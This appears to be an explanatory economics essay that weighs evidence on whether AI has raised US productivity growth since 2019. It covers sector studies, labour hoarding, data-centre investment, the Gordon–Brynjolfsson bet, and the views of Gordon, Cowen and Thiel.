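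If AI were raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the share of the sector's companies that had adopted AI, giving larger employers more weight. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

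The result depends heavily on retailing, where productivity growth accelerated sharply despite little use of AI. Excluding retailing more than doubles the correlation and makes it considerably less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson admits that this puts him on "thin statistical ice", because excluding a sector after seeing the results can create a misleading pattern. Retailing also shows that an industry's productivity growth can accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI, and the same could be true of industries that use it heavily.

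In Li's comparison for 2024–25, professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but the other heavy users of AI (information, finance and education) did not speed up. Luck tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity accelerated up to 2024.

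### Did companies release spare workers?

Luck's own explanation is labour hoarding. Companies that expected demand to return after the pandemic kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021. If a company employs 100 people for work that 95 could do, and five leave without being replaced, its output per worker rises by about 5 percent. The gain comes only once, so the resulting growth would be temporary. Luck found that the industries that had hoarded the most labour later slowed their growth in hours worked the most, even when he included the AI measures in the same calculation.

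This is good evidence that labour hoarding contributed to the acceleration, but it probably does not explain all of it. By Luck's figures, productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 percent after 2022. If hoarded labour accounted for all of the extra 1.1 points a year over four years, companies would have started with over 4 percent more hours of work than they needed and taken four years to shed them. Luck also describes hours as falling, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics records growth of 0.4 percent a year since 2019 and 0.2 percent over the latest year.

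He adds that the total stock of capital grew more slowly than before the pandemic, which he finds hard to reconcile with an AI boom. Both this and Li's finding that investment contributed more to productivity can be true, because output per hour depends on capital per hour. If capital grows by 3 percent and hours grow by 2 percent, capital per hour grows by about 1 percent. If capital grows by 2.5 percent and hours don't grow, capital per hour grows by 2.5 percent. Slower hiring can therefore raise investment's contribution to productivity growth even when the capital stock grows more slowly.

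The industry data in Luck's test of productivity end in 2024, before many companies used AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. The evidence so far makes it unlikely that AI had a large effect on productivity before 2025, but it doesn't show how much AI has contributed since.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began to assume in its forecasts for Congress that AI would raise future productivity. Luck estimates that if the recent gains came from hoarded labour and disappear completely, the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

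### What the data centres added

AI could also have raised growth through companies' spending on building it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, without investment in data centres and information technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Many readers took this to mean that the economy depended on AI for its growth.

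Subtracting the investment alone exaggerates its effect. If a company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million but so do imports, and GDP does not change. Building data centres also uses workers and savings that would otherwise have gone to other projects.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to allow for these effects. Spending on data centres and their equipment had exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and he assumed that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. In the simulation, this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices made people richer and led them to spend more, which brought the total increase to about 0.6 percent.

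Higher interest rates, which the central bank uses to restrain the extra demand, offset part of the gain. Outside computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Factory construction fell 22 percent in a year.

The Decoder suggested that AI's apparent effect on growth might come from this building boom and not from more productive work. Furman estimates that the boom raised output by about 0.6 percent. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because output per hour is about 5 percent higher than it would have been at its 2007–19 growth rate. Some of the 0.6 percent also came from employing people who would otherwise have been unemployed, which raises output but not output per hour.

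Furman left out any gains from using AI. He thinks these gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In March, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) had reported that Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson that AI was raising national productivity. The two statements are compatible if Furman always thought the effect was small, though his later wording is much more cautious than Brynjolfsson's.

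### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

Gordon and Brynjolfsson registered their $400 bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so the growth rate would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win.

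Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Growth of 1.8 percent a year for ten years would raise output per hour by 19.5 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, after six and three quarter years at 2.3 percent, it had already risen by about 16.6 percent. The rate he needs for the remaining three and a quarter years is therefore

(1.195 / 1.166)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 0.8 percent a year

Gordon can win only if growth drops below that, to less than the average of the 2010s. If growth returned to 1.5 percent, the rate of 2007–19, the ten-year average would still be about 2.0 percent. If later revisions cut the average so far from 2.3 to 2.1 percent, Brynjolfsson would need about 1.2 percent a year from now on to win.

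A win for Brynjolfsson would show that Gordon was too pessimistic about the decade, but the bet's terms do not mention AI, and growth could be faster for other reasons. Li's figure of 2.5 percent a year since early 2023, together with the bureau's average, implies growth of nearly 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and early 2023, so Brynjolfsson was already slightly ahead when only a few companies were using generative AI. The threshold is also below the average since 1947, so productivity growth could pass it by returning to normal after an unusually poor decade.

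A loss would not have shown that AI was useless either, since a J-curve could still have been hiding its benefits. To isolate AI's effect, a bet would have to compare companies or industries that adopted it with similar ones that did not.

### Gordon since 2022

Gordon has continued to explain the productivity record without giving AI a large role. *A New Interpretation of Productivity Growth Dynamics* (Gordon and Sayed, 2022) found that service industries whose staff could work from home accounted for all of the productivity growth during the pandemic. Productivity soared and then slumped in industries that make goods, and fell in services that need personal contact, such as restaurants.

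In a revised version of *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, Gordon and Sayed (2024) asked why productivity grew more slowly in 2010–19 than in any other decade of American history. They attribute much of the pattern to the business cycle, because employers adjust their staff gradually when output changes. This supports Gordon's argument about AI, since it gives another reason for growth to recover in the 2020s. But it weakens his long-range forecast, because if part of the slow growth of the 2010s was temporary, that decade is a poor guide to the years up to 2040. His forecast of 1.20 percent a year covers the whole economy, where productivity usually grows a little more slowly than in nonfarm business, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between 1.20 and 2.3 percent.

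Gordon spoke to Marketplace about the bet in March 2025. He accepted that AI would raise productivity but said, "It's not going to be a revolution." He called the smartphone and the app economy minor compared with the change from horses to trucks or from trains to aeroplanes, and doubted that AI could automate enough tasks to make a large difference. He also said he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him. He appears to have made no public statement on AI since then, so it is not known whether the figures for 2025 and 2026 have changed his mind.

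### Cowen and the sectors that resist change

Cowen thinks far more highly of AI than Gordon does, but his growth forecast is also modest. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. He reasoned that government, health care, education and non-profits make up about half of the American economy, and that most of them would be slow to use AI well. A public university or a hospital can survive for decades without adopting a better method, while a software company that ignores one may lose its customers within a few years.

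If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth in the half of the economy that responds to it and nothing in the other half, total growth rises by half a point. In 2011 Cowen criticised the slow progress of government, education and health care. Those sectors are now his main reason for expecting AI to have a moderate effect despite its power. In his account, they limit growth much as weak links do in Jones's models.

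Cowen holds this forecast even though he rates AI's abilities highly. In April 2025, when OpenAI released its o3 model, he wrote on his blog that he considered it artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. He treats this advance as one of several things that growth requires, whereas someone who expects a singularity would treat it as the start of rapid acceleration.

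Even if productivity growth rose by half a percentage point from 1.5 percent, it would still be slower than in 1920–70. The forecast is also hard to test, because a single revision to the latest data changed the annual rate by 0.3 points.

His argument is strongest for the next decade. Over a longer period, new firms may find ways around slow institutions, for example by selling medical advice or tutoring directly to the public, and hospitals that resist AI in 2026 may accept it by 2046. But Baumol's cost disease suggests that sectors with slow productivity growth will take up a growing share of the economy, which would make their resistance matter more over time.

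### Thiel's comparison with the internet

In 2014 Thiel thought strong AI was too remote to worry about in this century, but he revised his opinion of AI's abilities after ChatGPT. In an April 2024 conversation with Cowen, he guessed that AI would threaten people who are good at mathematics more than those who are good with words. He had heard that models would be able to solve American mathematics olympiad problems within three to five years.

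In June 2025 Peter Thiel told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he still broadly believed the stagnation thesis, though he had never meant that progress had stopped completely. He placed AI somewhere between a trivial invention and a total transformation of society. He roughly compared it to the internet of the late 1990s, which he thought might have added one percentage point to annual growth for 10 to 15 years.

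That estimate is twice as large as Cowen's and more optimistic than Thiel made it sound. By Gordon's figures, the internet-era revival added a little over one percentage point to annual productivity growth for only eight years. An extra point on top of 1.5 percent would raise growth to 2.5 percent, close to its average before 1970, for 10 to 15 years. By the measures Thiel used in 2011, the stagnation would largely be over during that time.

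Thiel was dissatisfied because the progress was narrow. He took the constant talk about AI as an admission that little else was advancing, and said he would prefer progress in many fields, including space travel and treatments for dementia. This repeats his contrast between bits and atoms, with AI belonging to bits.

He also doubted that a lack of intelligence was holding science back. He thought dementia researchers had spent decades on one unsuccessful theory, and that more intelligence would not help a field that rewards conformity. If he is right, AI systems trained to agree with the experts could produce more research of the same kind. But medicine has other obstacles too, and cheaper, faster testing of unpopular ideas could weaken a consensus even if most researchers, human or artificial, still preferred it.
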